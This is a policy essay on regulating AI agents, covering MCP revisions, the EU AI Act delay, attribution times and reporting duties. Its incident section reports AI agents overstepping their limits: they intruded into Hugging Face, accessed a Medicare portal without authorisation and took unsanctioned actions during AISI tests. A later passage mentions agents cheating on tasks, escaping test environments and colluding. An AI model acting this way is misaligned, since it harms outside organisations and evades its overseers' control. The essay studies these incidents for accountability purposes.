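MCP's maintainers rewrote the specification faster than they could retire dynamic client registration, the method that many developers implemented unsafely. They took 16 months to formally deprecate it, which means new software shouldn't use it. Their own policy normally prevents them from removing it before July 2027, 28 months after they introduced it.

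It is much harder to find out how many servers followed, because MCP's maintainers have no shared usage data and outside researchers have mostly measured whether servers check identity at all, not which revision they follow. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working remote servers, of which about 41% had no authentication, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and 30% used OAuth. They published these figures in May 2026, 14 months after OAuth entered the specification.

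A server without OAuth isn't necessarily breaking the rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and says only that remote servers supporting it "should" follow the specification, although some researchers describe OAuth as mandatory. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal system, open by mistake, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 customer records.

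*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers audited in July 2026 lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% of the servers Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the gap doesn't show that practice got worse.

Adoption was slow for other parts of MCP too. The March 2025 revision replaced the method for carrying messages to remote servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that by August only 95 of 341 client programs supported the new method.

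Padilla also found that 41.6% of 464 confirmed servers had disappeared three days later. Such rapid turnover could make revision easier because nobody has to repair a server that no longer exists, much as expiring certificates helped browser makers. But new servers inherit the faults of the software they are built from. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined MCP's official software kits for Python and TypeScript. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, yet the researchers confirmed 13 places where the Python kit didn't enforce the specification and 19 in the TypeScript kit. When they tested two of these gaps on public servers, all 32 servers that completed the connection accepted badly formed data that the specification forbids.

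Hosting companies may influence security more than the wording of the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found, in a small sample from June 2025, that 53 of 56 reachable servers on the hosting platform Smithery required authentication, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Smithery checks identity at a gateway in front of all its servers, so their developers don't have to do anything. Careful developers may also prefer Smithery, so the gateway may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who wants a revision to spread quickly should probably start with the few companies that can apply it for everyone else.

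### A policy for retiring old rules

At first, MCP's maintainers had no consistent way to withdraw a feature. In March 2025 they added batching, which lets software send several requests together, and removed it 12 weeks later without warning. Other features stayed "deprecated" or "soft-deprecated" with no date for removal. Large companies that use MCP complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

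The Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy, adopted with the July 2026 revision, requires anyone who proposes to retire a feature to give reasons and explain what developers should use instead. The replacement must be available by the time the deprecation warning takes effect. Developers then have at least 12 months before the core maintainers may remove the feature, or 90 days if attackers are exploiting a flaw that nobody can fix in place. A public list gives the earliest removal date for each deprecated feature.

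In the same release, and without a year's warning, the maintainers removed the opening exchange of messages that every MCP connection had used. They published a trial version of the revision first, and newer software can still check whether it is connecting to an older server. Even so, developers had reason to wonder how firm the 12-month promise was.

A uniform 12-month period can also be too long. According to the policy document, it would have delayed the removal of batching by a year, and the document leaves open whether experimental features should have a shorter period. A shorter period would suit agent identifiers, since a data field that three shops use needs less protection than one that every bank reads. Developers who seldom update their software could also miss the warning that a feature will be removed. If a kit supports only the latest revision, they could move directly from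 a version released before the warning to one released after the removal.

Waiting to revise a rule can make the change more disruptive when use is growing quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls through MCP as in January. The work of changing the protocol did not grow 98-fold, because it depends on the number of servers and companies using MCP rather than the number of calls. But fixing a fault in January would have disrupted far less activity than making the same fix in August.

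MCP also shows the limits of version numbers. In August 2026, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry of MCP servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, about half had changed what they advertised. Two in five had made silent changes, such as rewriting a description while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when those change. An investigator who knows which server an agent used in March may therefore not know what that server did. For accountability, a version number has to cover both the rule and the behaviour the rule applies to.

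### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

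The official reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what a requirement such as adequate logging meant, and might have built the wrong system.

Politics also played a part. ComplexDiscovery reports that Arba Kokalari, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led work on the amendment, presented it as a way to keep technology companies in Europe. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment was also one of ten packages to simplify EU law, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The pressure to simplify therefore did not come only from problems with AI.

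Critics wanted to keep the original date. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and other groups asked the Commission to drop the plans. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might have no recourse and might not even know about the decision.

Legislators postponed the duties after learning that companies lacked the standards they needed. In that respect they adapted to evidence, but the change only delayed the response to harm from AI. They could not have learned whether the duties themselves were too strict or too weak, because the duties had never applied.

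The Commission's first draft was closer to adaptive regulation. According to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*, the draft linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and support tools. Legislators replaced this trigger with fixed dates, which companies can plan around more easily. However, stand-alone systems will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year, and if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators pass another amendment.

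Legislators could also have used the extra 16 months to collect evidence, but they postponed the logging duties with the rest. They could, for example, have postponed the more complicated duties but still required high-risk systems to keep basic logs from August 2026, as the Act originally required. Some companies would have had to convert those logs to a standard format later, but they would have kept the evidence. Legislators also gave member states until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, which leaves only four months to learn from the last ones before the first high-risk duties apply.

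### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has taken a lighter approach, issuing guidance instead of law. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In it, the authority asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The authority described the framework as a living document and invited comments and examples from companies that use agents.

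This kind of guidance is easy to correct. The authority can publish a better version without waiting for parliament, and companies that followed the old one haven't broken any law. But a company that ignores the guidance doesn't have to explain why, and the companies that send in examples are likely to be those with good results. Singapore could learn more by making one narrow part compulsory, such as reporting serious incidents, and leaving the rest as advice.

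### Uncertainty and influence at reviews

Companies often object that they can't invest in complying with a rule that may soon change. Suppose it costs a shop £12,000 to connect to an agent registry. Over ten years that is £1,200 a year, but if the rule changes after two years, it is £6,000 a year, and the shop may prefer to do nothing. If the regulator promises that existing connections will keep working for three years after any change, the shop would still get five years of use, at £2,400 a year. The regulator can still revise the rule for new connections.

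The timing of changes also affects whether companies take the next deadline seriously. Companies that prepared for the AI Act's August 2026 deadline paid for work that the law didn't yet require, while those that waited saved money. If legislators postpone a deadline at the last minute, more companies will probably wait next time, and their lack of preparation will be an argument for postponing again.

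Another objection is that reviews give powerful companies repeated chances to weaken a rule. They know what compliance costs them and can pay people to argue about it at every review, while a person refused a loan may not know that a model was involved. Permanent rules don't solve this problem, because companies can influence the first version too, and a bad permanent rule is harder to repair. To protect a review from this influence, the reviewer can publish the data before hearing from anyone, explain any decision that goes against the data, and pay for expert advice to groups that couldn't otherwise afford it. Paying for advice would address Collingridge's concern about unequal funding.

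### Clauses for a revisable rule

Suppose a regulator wants shopping agents to carry a pseudonymous identifier for any purchase above £100. The table gives an example of each clause that would help people revise this rule. All the figures and dates are invented.

| Clause | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Each purchase record states the version of the rule and of the agent's software | Silent changes under the same name |
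| Named reviewer | One official publishes a decision every March, and consumer groups can sue if it is late | Reviews that nobody carries out |
| Data to be collected | Registries report disputes, stolen identifiers and the time taken to find who was responsible | Reviews without evidence |
| Trigger | Thefts above a set level, or a petition from affected customers, start an early review | Harm between planned reviews |
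| Migration period | Old identifiers work for 12 months after a change, or 90 days if criminals are exploiting a flaw | Sudden costs for those who complied |
| Default | If the official makes no decision, the requirement continues but nobody may add new uses for the data | Accidental expiry or expansion |

An independent body should check some of the data, since a registry's operator may not want to report the registry's failures. Testing also needs to go beyond the version a company declares, because MCP's official kits passed their tests while leaving out parts of the specification.

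The default, which applies if nobody acts, deserves the most thought because officials miss deadlines and legislatures get stuck. It should depend on whether wrongly keeping a rule or wrongly letting it lapse would be harder to undo. A duty to keep basic records should continue and a power to reveal the people behind identifiers should expire, since neither lost evidence nor lost privacy can be restored. Permission to create companies run by AI should also expire, but existing ones should keep enough money to meet their contracts and pay anyone they have harmed.

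## Deciding how much early information is enough

Even a rule with good review clauses needs a starting date, and choosing that date means deciding how much evidence about agents' harms to wait for. Some of that evidence already exists, because many of the problems with agents predate them.

### Old risks in new software

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation to see where Collingridge's dilemma caused the most trouble. Parson found that a technology's newness was a poor predictor of trouble, because regulators coped fairly well with new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. If a factory with untried machinery released a known pollutant, for example, regulators understood how the pollutant spread and which rules would limit it. Regulators often acted late,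 as with cars, when millions of polluting vehicles were already on the road, but they eventually caught up.

Regulators had much more trouble when scientists discovered that something did harm in a previously unknown way. One of Parson's examples is photochemical smog, which the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced to car exhaust in Los Angeles in the 1950s. People already knew that cars produced exhaust, but not what the exhaust did in the air. Discoveries like this tend to cause delay because scientists disagree about them at first, companies with money at stake join the argument, and regulators may lack the legal powers to respond.

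By this standard, shared credentials and impersonation are familiar problems. Companies have dealt for decades with employees who share passwords and callers who give false numbers, and they know what helps. In July, ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advised organisations to monitor their agents, log their actions and keep a way to stop them. A regulator that wants each agent to have its own credential doesn't need to wait for a study of how much harm shared credentials cause.

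Copied agents are a new problem, because no employee can be duplicated in a second along with their passwords and memories. Agents without an evident principal are also a new problem. Hadfield and colleagues warn that AIs with no person behind them might run themselves on poorly monitored computers, which would leave no legal person to link to an identifier. Long delegation chains are only partly new. Phone companies faced short ones when calls passed through several resellers, but agents can build much longer chains in seconds. Better evidence about these problems could change which rules are sensible, so it may be worth waiting for.

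Parson found two other kinds of risk hard to control, and agents have features of both. In one, the harm depends mainly on how people react. For example, when cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Users could similarly undermine a disclosure rule by switching to agents that don't disclose. The other kind comes from technologies defined so loosely that rules miss their target, and Parson lists AI among them. A regulator can avoid some of this trouble by writing rules for particular acts, such as opening a bank account, instead of for everything called an agent.

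Sorting risks this way is easier in hindsight. In 1908 the car's familiar problem was dust, and a careful official might have put exhaust in the same category. The sorting is a good reason to act early on familiar problems, but it may miss some of the new ones.

### Attribution times in 2026

Attribution time is the time between an agent's harmful action and the identification of the party responsible for it. Three incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some of the first real-world values.

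Agents from OpenAI compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. By 16 July, it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the agents did, but it still did not know which model was behind them (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and publicly named its models on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's very good record of events was enough to repair its systems, but without an identifier for the agents, it could not find out whom to hold responsible.

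The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The agency had not detected the breach on its own, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

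In the third case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. A security alert on the morning of 28 July led staff to review one agent's activity within minutes and stop all the runs within an hour.

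| | Harmful action | Operator recognised its own agents | Victim learned who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 20 July, after 9 days |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August, after up to 54 days | 11 September, after 84 days |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July, after 3 days | No date given, but before AISI published its report |

The times in the table are measured from the first harmful action. Attribution time needs a more exact definition, because OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident at least 29 days before it told the agency. A regulator should record both when the operator found out and when the victim did. Better monitoring is needed if the operator takes a long time to find out, and a duty to notify is needed if the victim does.

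Infosecurity Magazine contrasts AISI's quick response with the delay in Australia and credits AISI's monitoring. That is fair, but the hour AISI took shows how fast an operator can stop agents it already knows are its own, not how fast a stranger could have traced them. AISI also admits that its general security monitoring raised the alert, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

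In all three cases the operator came forward. None of the victims traced the agents to their operator without help, so the incidents don't show how long it would take to find an operator who wanted to hide. All three also happened during internal training or testing, where companies keep unusually detailed logs. A fault in a commercial shopping agent might take longer to trace, or might never be noticed.

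In a fourth case, according to Fortune (2026), AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, and roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The names were a visible clue but weak evidence, because anyone can choose an account name. The wiki's moderators were deleting the pages in June, but outside researchers did not publish their report on the agents until September. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI acknowledged the incident after Reuters had reported on it.

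### Signs to watch

Attribution time is one of several signs that could tell a rule-maker whether to act. The table gives the nearest current value for each.

| Sign | Nearest current value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution time, until the victim knows | 9 and 84 days in two incidents | Covers only operators who came forward |
| Share of incidents never traced | Unknown | Some victims never notice an agent was involved |
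| Agents with their own credentials | 1 of 30 leading agents signs its requests | A signature may identify only the service |
| Agents that disclose they are automated | 21 of 30 provide no disclosure | Based on companies' public documents |
| Speed of migration after a protocol change | 95 of 341 client programs supported MCP's new message method after five months | One change to one protocol |

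The figures on credentials and disclosure come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. No public information was available for 17% of the entries overall, but the share was 56% for entries about safety (135 of 240). Developers of only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 23 of the 30 had no published results from outside testers.

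According to the AI Agent Index website, ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the index that signs its requests cryptographically. Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy* reports that seven agents publish stable labels or network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while many others imitate an ordinary Chrome browser. A shop would have little information for tracing a bad order to an agent that imitates Chrome.

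Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a company that keeps excellent records privately looks the same in the Index as one that keeps none. They asked every company to correct its entry, but only four gave substantive comments. For many business agents, it is unclear "whether monitoring for individual executions exists" (the Index, quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The figures are nearly a year old, a long time in this industry, and more agents may sign their requests by now. They are most useful as a baseline for the next edition.

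The Index reports that nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which is encouraging for anyone who has to act late. Parson attributes the good safety record of nuclear power and aviation partly to the small number of competent organisations that run them, which let regulators build precautions into the whole system before they fully understood the risks. The three model suppliers could build in similar precautions for the agents that use their models.

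A company can check its own position with less effort. Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one agent and one important action it took last week, then trying to show from existing records who the agent was, what it was allowed to do, why that action was permitted and what influenced it. If agents share a service account or borrow a user's token, the records often won't show which agent acted. If regulators asked a hundred companies to try this and report the results, they would have a rough figure, which nobody has now, for the share of agents with their own credentials.

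### Act now or wait for an audit

This example, with invented figures, shows when waiting for better evidence is worthwhile. A requirement for shopping agents to carry identifiers costs 20 units. Its benefits are worth 80 if untraceable harm is common and only 5 if it is rare. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that such harm is common. The expected net value of acting now is therefore 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 − 20 = 7.5.

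The regulator could instead commission an audit that is right 80% of the time, and impose the requirement only if the audit finds that the harm is common. There is a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance that the harm is common and the audit detects it, for a net gain of 60. There is also a 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% chance that the harm is rare and the audit wrongly finds that it is common, for a net loss of 15. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.24 × 60 − 0.14 × 15 = 12.3, which is 4.8 more than that of imposing the requirement now. This difference is the quasi-option value of waiting, and the most the regulator should pay for the audit.

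Delay may also make the requirement more expensive, because more shops will have built systems without it. The audit leads to a requirement 38% of the time, so each extra unit of cost reduces the value of waiting by 0.38. Waiting is still better than acting now unless the cost rises above about 32.6.

So far the calculation ignores the harm that agents do during the wait. Suppose the value of the requirement is spread evenly over ten years and the audit takes one year. A requirement imposed after the audit is then worth 72 or 4.5 instead of 80 or 5, and the value of waiting falls to 0.24 × 52 − 0.14 × 15.5 = 10.3. Waiting is still better than acting at once, but the break-even cost of imposing the requirement later falls from 32.6 to about 27.4. Each further year reduces the value of waiting by about 2, so an audit that took more than about two years and five months would be worse than acting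 at once, even if the cost of the requirement stayed at 20.

If agent use is growing quickly, most of the harm will come in the later years, so a short delay loses less than these figures suggest. But growth also means more shops will have to change their systems, so the cost is more likely to rise.

The regulator's starting estimate matters more than the exact payoffs. Waiting for a one-year audit is the best choice only if the regulator puts the chance that the harm is common between about 7% and 39%. Above that range, the audit is too unlikely to change the decision to justify the lost year. Below it, even a finding that the harm is common would probably be a false alarm, so the regulator should do nothing for now.

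Waiting also loses much of its advantage if the requirement is easy to cancel. Suppose the regulator imposes the requirement now, still runs the audit, and cancels the requirement after a year if the audit finds that the harm is rare. If cancelling recovers 15 of the 20 units, this plan is worth about 10.0, nearly as much as waiting. A regulator can therefore act on weaker evidence when a requirement is easy to cancel.

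### What thirty incidents can show

An audit of this kind might take a random sample of incidents and count those that investigators could not trace. Suppose it examines 30 and finds that all were traceable. The true share of untraceable incidents could still be nearly 10%. If it were exactly 10%, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 4% (0.9³⁰).

If a sample of *n* cases contains no examples of something, then by the statistical rule of three, its true rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The auditors would therefore need 300 incidents, all traceable, before they could say that the untraceable share was probably below 1%.

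A small sample can be enough for a decision. Suppose that "common" in the example means 10% of incidents and "rare" means 1%. If 30 incidents were all traceable, the regulator's estimate of the chance that untraceable harm is common should fall from 30% to about 2%, which is far too low to justify the requirement. An audit of only 16 incidents would be slightly more than 80% reliable if the auditors called untraceable harm common whenever they found at least one case. The 30 traceable incidents would be much weaker evidence if untraceable harm could do serious damage at only 5% of incidents, because a sample of that size would miss it about a fifth of the time.

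All of this assumes a random sample, which the auditors are unlikely to get. People report incidents when they know that something went wrong and who to complain about. The victim of an untraceable agent may know neither, as nearly happened to Services Australia. The incidents that matter most are then the least likely to be in the sample.

### Measuring what nobody records

The signs in the table are supposed to help a regulator decide whether to require identifiers and records, but most of the signs are hard to measure without them. A regulator who waits for proof that untraceable harm is common may therefore wait indefinitely.

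Partial measurements can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose investigators trace 60 of 100 incidents in ten days each and never trace the other 40. The average attribution time for traced incidents is ten days. New identifiers then let them trace 20 of the untraced incidents, which take 90 days each. Tracing has improved, but the average has risen to 30 days. A better measure is the share of all known incidents that investigators trace within a fixed period, such as 90 days. That share would have risen from 60% to 80%.

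Missing records also make an audit less accurate. Models had complete logs in the experiments where they searched agents' logs for the cause of a failure, but auditors would seldom have those. If missing records cut the accuracy of the audit in the example from 80% to 65%, waiting a year for it would be worth 6.3, less than the 7.5 from acting now.

A limited deployment could break the circle. The regulator might require identifiers and basic records for one year, at a few large shops, for purchases above a certain amount. If this pilot cost 2 units and restored the audit's accuracy to 80%, it would be worth 10.3 − 2 = 8.3, more than either alternative. This estimate leaves out any harm the pilot itself prevents, as well as the risk that the shops will treat the pilot's format as permanent. A fixed end date and a budget for replacing the format would reduce that risk.

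Regulators can get some evidence by staging incidents instead of waiting for them. Testers could place faulty orders through many kinds of agents, with the shops' general consent, then ask investigators to find out who was responsible. Because the testers already know who was responsible, they can count the failures exactly. They could include agents that carry no identifier and operators who refuse to help, neither of which featured in the incidents of 2026. At £10 an order, 300 tests would cost £3,000 plus staff time. Staged orders would show how traceable today's agents are, but not how often agents do harm in real use.

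### Model deployment cards

AI companies already hold much of the missing evidence, and Hadfield and colleagues propose that they publish some of it in "model deployment cards". When companies release a model, they usually publish a model card based mostly on tests done before release. A deployment card, published perhaps every quarter, would describe what the model did after release. One part would cover customers' use, including misuse, incidents reported to the police and how often agents cheat on tasks. The other would cover use inside the company, including attempts by agents to escape their test environment or to collude.

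The cards would be voluntary at first. Hadfield and colleagues expect that if one company publishes them, others will feel pressure to follow, and note that developers already have most of the data. Companies could share sensitive parts only with auditors and regulators.

The Medicare incident shows why this evidence would be useful. Only OpenAI had the logs that revealed it, and a card with a line for outside organisations affected would have had to include it. But a quarterly card would have been too slow to help Services Australia. OpenAI documented the incident by 12 August, after the second quarter had ended, so it would probably have appeared in the third-quarter card, published after 30 September. Even the email of 10 September, which was late, came before that. Quarterly cards are useful for measuring trends, but companies should also have a separate duty to notify victims within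 days.

Cards would also be hard to compare. A company that searches billions of runs for bad behaviour will find more than one that searches a thousand, and so will look worse. Each company should therefore state on its card how many runs it checked and how. For attribution, it should give three dates for every incident that affected an outsider: when the agent acted, when the company found out, and when it told the victim. Hadfield and colleagues list none of these dates among their metrics.

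Social pressure may not spread the practice very far. Publishing safety evaluations for particular agents is similarly voluntary, and developers had done so for only four of the 30 agents in the Index. Cards also leave out incidents the company never detected, and operators who run downloadable models on their own computers have no reason to publish anything.

A legal duty to report would fix some of this. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November 2026, says that Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. The government plans to include the duty in a 2027 bill, along with a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of intrusions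 by their agents. Until then, companies decide for themselves what to disclose. In a statement reported by Citizen Digital, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment.

A reporting duty is a good candidate for early action because it requires little foresight and is easy to withdraw. It also produces evidence needed for other decisions. The main danger is that companies might look less hard for incidents they would have to report, so inspectors would need the power to check.

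### A closing window or permission by default

People who read the same evidence still disagree about whether to wait. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue for acting now, saying that agents are at an early stage, that the chance to make sure people deploy them responsibly "may soon close", and that adding safety measures to a widely used technology is often costly and cumbersome. Their main concern is how agents from different companies behave together, which no company can test alone. They mention the flash crash of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in the US stock market.

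Events since then support their view of the pace. They described agents as limited to fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights and managing calendars, and within about a year agents had broken into Hugging Face. The history of older networks supports only part of their view of retrofitting. Source-address filters are still incomplete after 26 years, but browser makers and card networks made large repairs long after millions of people already depended on the systems. The time available therefore differs between measures, and a general warning that it is running out is little help in choosing among them.

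Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes the opposite case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear unless someone can make a strong case that an invention will do serious harm. In his view, rules based on worst cases prevent benefits that, like the harms, nobody can foresee. He prefers lawsuits and other remedies after the fact, along with education and social pressure.

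This argument has some force for agents. Most early forecasts about a technology are wrong, and a compulsory registry designed in 2026 could exclude small developers or keep out a better design. The loss would be hard to notice, because nobody counts unbuilt products. The parable of the car also supports Thierer here, since Lord Montagu's warning about drastic legislation in 1908 was reasonable on the evidence he had.

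But remedies after the fact need someone to sue and some proof of what happened. Anyone who wants courts to handle harms from agents has good reason to want identifiers and records first, even if they would leave the details to companies. Thierer's approach therefore counts more against licences, bans and detailed design rules than against a basic traceability requirement. The remaining disagreement is whether companies will build enough of this infrastructure without being required to, and the Index suggests that most had not by the end of 2025.

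Evidence about migration speed should change people's minds most, because both sides depend on an assumption about it. If most software adopts a corrected identifier within a few months, the chance to fix mistakes is not disappearing quickly, and supporters of early action should be willing to wait for better evidence. If adoption takes years even when a flaw is serious, those who prefer to fix problems later should accept more rules now. The table's one figure on migration speed slightly favours early action, but it comes from a change that was not an urgent repair.

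The share of untraced incidents would matter more to Thierer's side. If investigators in staged tests could not find the operator in one case in ten, lawsuits would be an unreliable remedy for many victims. If investigators traced all 300 test orders, including those from operators who refused to help, supporters of early action would have a much weaker case for compulsory identifiers, though not necessarily a weaker case for keeping records.

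Parson's advice falls between the two positions. Where harm could be serious and knowledge will stay poor, he would have governments impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, provided they can tighten, loosen or redirect them later. He would also give technical bodies more power to make those changes, and accepts that this takes some power away from elected bodies. For agents, how much this loss matters depends on what the technical body controls. It could change the fields in an incident report without taking much power from legislators, but deciding when to reveal the people behind identifiers is a major power that legislators should keep.
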